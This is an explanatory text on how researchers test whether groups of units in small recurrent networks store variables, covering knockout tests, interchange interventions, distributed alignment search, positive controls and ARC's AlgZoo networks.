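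Comparing variables can also be misleading when some are harder to compute than others. One mistake at any step reverses the parity answer, so slight general damage might ruin parity and spare the easier questions. The row for group A in the first table would therefore be weak evidence by itself that group A is specific to parity. The rows for B and C strengthen it, because those knockouts damage other answers and leave parity intact. So do the random groups, because knocking them out would also ruin parity if any damage were enough.

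Random groups should match the candidate groups in typical activity as well as in size, because zeroing units that are already near zero changes little. The researcher should also choose the groups on one set of strings and measure the damage on another. Otherwise, picking the most specific of many candidate groups will exaggerate how specific it is.

### Writing in a different value

Knocking out a group of units cannot show whether the group stores a variable or keeps the storage working. If a latch needs a second unit to hold its gate shut, removing either unit erases the bit. An interchange intervention can distinguish the two roles. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies the group's values from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as a known algorithm predicts.

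*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. Suppose a group stores the sum of the first two numbers, and an experimenter replaces its values with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. The output should then be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the group held only one of the three numbers, the output would be 9. If it held the total, the output would be 15, and if it had no effect, the output would still be 6. Zeroing the group could show that the network depends on it, but would not distinguish these possibilities as clearly.

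If every swap gives the predicted result, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to interventions in the same way. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory and measures approximate matches by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted result.

In the two-unit parity network, copying both units from another run always makes the network continue from that run's parity. Copying only $u$ works for 62.5% of random pairs of runs, but doing nothing would work for 50%, because half of the pairs already have the same parity. On pairs with different parities, copying $u$ works only half the time.

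The test becomes trivial if the group is too large, because copying the entire hidden state from one run to another always makes a recurrent network continue as the first run would, whatever algorithm it uses. Researchers can avoid this by choosing pairs of runs that differ in several variables and requiring the swap to change only one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies a strict version of this test to the carry in addition, where exchanging the carry between two problems should change only one digit of the answer. The best swaps found for two versions of a language model produced the exact predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of new problems. This is evidence against the proposed locations for the carry, but it does not show that the models have no carry.

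Geiger and colleagues also tested trained networks on a logical reasoning task. A transformer that answered 88% of the problems correctly partly matched their proposed algorithm, while an LSTM that answered 46% correctly did not. The LSTM had not learned the task, so there was little reason to expect it to implement the algorithm.

### How the choice of axes changes what units mean

In a purely linear network, the individual units can be arbitrary. Suppose

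$$h_t = U h_{t-1} + W x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

and let $Q$ be a rotation matrix. A second network with the hidden state $Qh_t$ and the weights $QUQ^\top$, $QW$ and $CQ^\top$ gives the same output for every input, because each $Q^\top$ undoes a $Q$. But its units hold different quantities.

For example, let unit 1 hold the running total $a$ of one input and unit 2 the running total $b$ of another. Zeroing unit 1 erases $a$ and leaves $b$ intact. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the units hold $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt{2}$. If $a$ is 6 and $b$ is 2, zeroing unit 1 now makes the network output 2 and −2, so both totals are wrong. Knockouts would show separate functions in the original network and general damage in the rotated one, although the two networks behave identically when intact.

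Non-linear functions restrict this freedom because they act on each unit separately. Rotating the vector (2, 0) by 45 degrees and then applying tanh gives about (0.89, 0.89), while applying tanh first and then rotating gives (0.68, 0.68). With tanh, the only rotations or reflections that make no difference are those that reorder units or flip their signs. With ReLU, an analyst can reorder units or multiply them by positive constants, as long as the weights change to compensate. The restriction is weak where the function is almost linear. For example, tanh(0.1) is 0.0997, so if all units stay near zero, a rotation makes little difference at each step.

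Gates also multiply each unit separately, but they fix the axes only if different units have different gate values. If every gate equals 0.9, the gates shrink the whole hidden state by a tenth, which is the same operation in any rotated coordinates.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found two storage patterns in GRUs trained to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. With 1,024 units, the update gates closed sharply at different positions in the sequence, so different units stored different positions. With 64 units, all the gates closed gradually together, and each position was stored at its own scale, like the digits in 3.72. The network outputs the symbol with the largest scale and removes it from the hidden state, which leaves the next symbol with the largest scale.

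| Measure | 64 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly | 97% | 100% |
| Successful swaps of separate directions for each position | 0% | 100% |
| Successful changes of a symbol at its position's scale | 87% | 94% |

The small networks solve the task, but a search for one direction or set of directions per position finds nothing. The same kind of search worked on networks with 64 or fewer units that did not receive their own outputs as input, so network size alone does not explain the failure.

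### Searching for directions instead of units

Even when non-linear functions fix the axes, a variable can still be spread across several units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) shows that a network with perfect accuracy can fail interchange tests when the researcher assigns variables to separate sets of units. Its method, distributed alignment search, keeps the network's weights unchanged and learns a rotation of the hidden state so that swapping a few rotated coordinates has the predicted effect.

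Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested both approaches on recurrent networks that read between 1 and 20 symbols and then had to produce the same number. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units closely tracked the count. Swapping both units' values gave the predicted output only 39.9% of the time, and the errors had no consistent pattern. In an LSTM of this size, swapping a single learned direction worked 82.6% of the time. The learned direction could include the memory cells as well as the hidden state. If swapping the two units left the memory cells unchanged, the old count stored there might partly explain the errors.

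Successfully swapping a direction supports a claim about the whole hidden state, not about a group of units. It also may not identify the algorithm. In one version of the task, Grant and colleagues used invertible linear maps, which are more flexible than rotations, and achieved over 95% success for two different programs. One program counts up while reading and down while responding. The other keeps two counts and stops when they are equal. The single count is the difference between those two counts, which may be why one network fits both descriptions.

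The test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly weak assumptions that, for any network and any algorithm, some map aligns the two. One assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden states, so a flexible enough map can identify the input and compute the algorithm's answer itself. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on identifying a sentence's indirect object in randomly initialised language models, although these models cannot do the task. A researcher can guard against this by restricting the map in advance and running the same search on an untrained network.

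### Positive controls

When a search finds no functional groups, either the network has none or the method cannot detect them. Testing the method on a positive control, a network whose correct grouping is already known, can help distinguish these cases. Examples include Hintze and Adami's composite digit network and the ring-attractor networks used to test knockouts in short time windows. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to create a positive control by training a network to give the right outputs both in normal use and after activation swaps at a chosen location, so that the units there come to play the role of a chosen variable.

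When the answer is known, researchers can also check an explanation separately from its predictions. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* scores models of a simulated zebrafish on how well they predict its activity and on how closely their internal influences match the simulation's. Only the first score would be available for a real animal.

A method that succeeds on a positive control may still fail on ordinary trained networks. Built-in groups usually do not overlap, contain no spare copies and follow the unit axes, but ordinary training guarantees none of these properties. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Small changes in the training settings led to qualitatively different algorithms, and some networks ran several in parallel. A method tested only on networks with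 one algorithm per group could easily fail on these networks. To find where a method starts to fail, researchers could make the controls harder by adding spare copies of a built-in group, letting two groups share units, or making the known variables correlate.

### AlgZoo: small networks that remain hard to explain

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026 as test cases for full explanation. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each one performs a simple task with exact rules. ARC has worked most on recurrent networks of ReLU units that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest:

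| Units | Sequence length | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Almost 100% | Complete |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

ARC judges an explanation by whether one can use it to predict the network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on sample inputs. The prediction should be at least as precise as an estimate from random sampling with the same amount of computation.

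The smallest network works by subtraction. In a version that ARC built by hand, unit 1 ends with the second number minus the first, and unit 2 with the first minus the second, with negative results replaced by zero. Given 3 and then 5, the units end at 2 and 0, and the output weights turn this into "first position", the correct answer because 3 is the second largest number. The trained network does nearly the same, but its weights don't balance exactly. From the size of the imbalance, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

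Checking every case separately for the 32-parameter network would take too much work to count as a good explanation. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

In the network with 432 parameters, ARC rescaled the units, which does not affect the behaviour of a ReLU network, and found that units 2 and 4 work together. Approximately, unit 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it:

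| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The sum of the two units is the largest number so far, which neither unit reliably encodes alone. Three more units use this pair's values. Unit 7, for example, encodes the maximum minus the latest number.

ARC could not explain the other 11 units, most of which are more densely connected. It extended the pattern it had found to build a 22-unit network by hand, which reached 99% accuracy. Most units of the trained network have no known counterpart in the hand-built one, so the hand-built network shows one way to solve the task but not how the trained network solves it.

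Others have since tried to explain the same network. One found a formula that accounts for 99.2% of the variance in four units, using the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest arrived. Keane provisionally sorted the units into comparators, "wave" neurons, "bridge" neurons and three special cases, two of which are units 2 and 4. Almost every knockout severely reduced the network's accuracy, so the damage would look general from knockouts alone, even though several units have clear and different roles.
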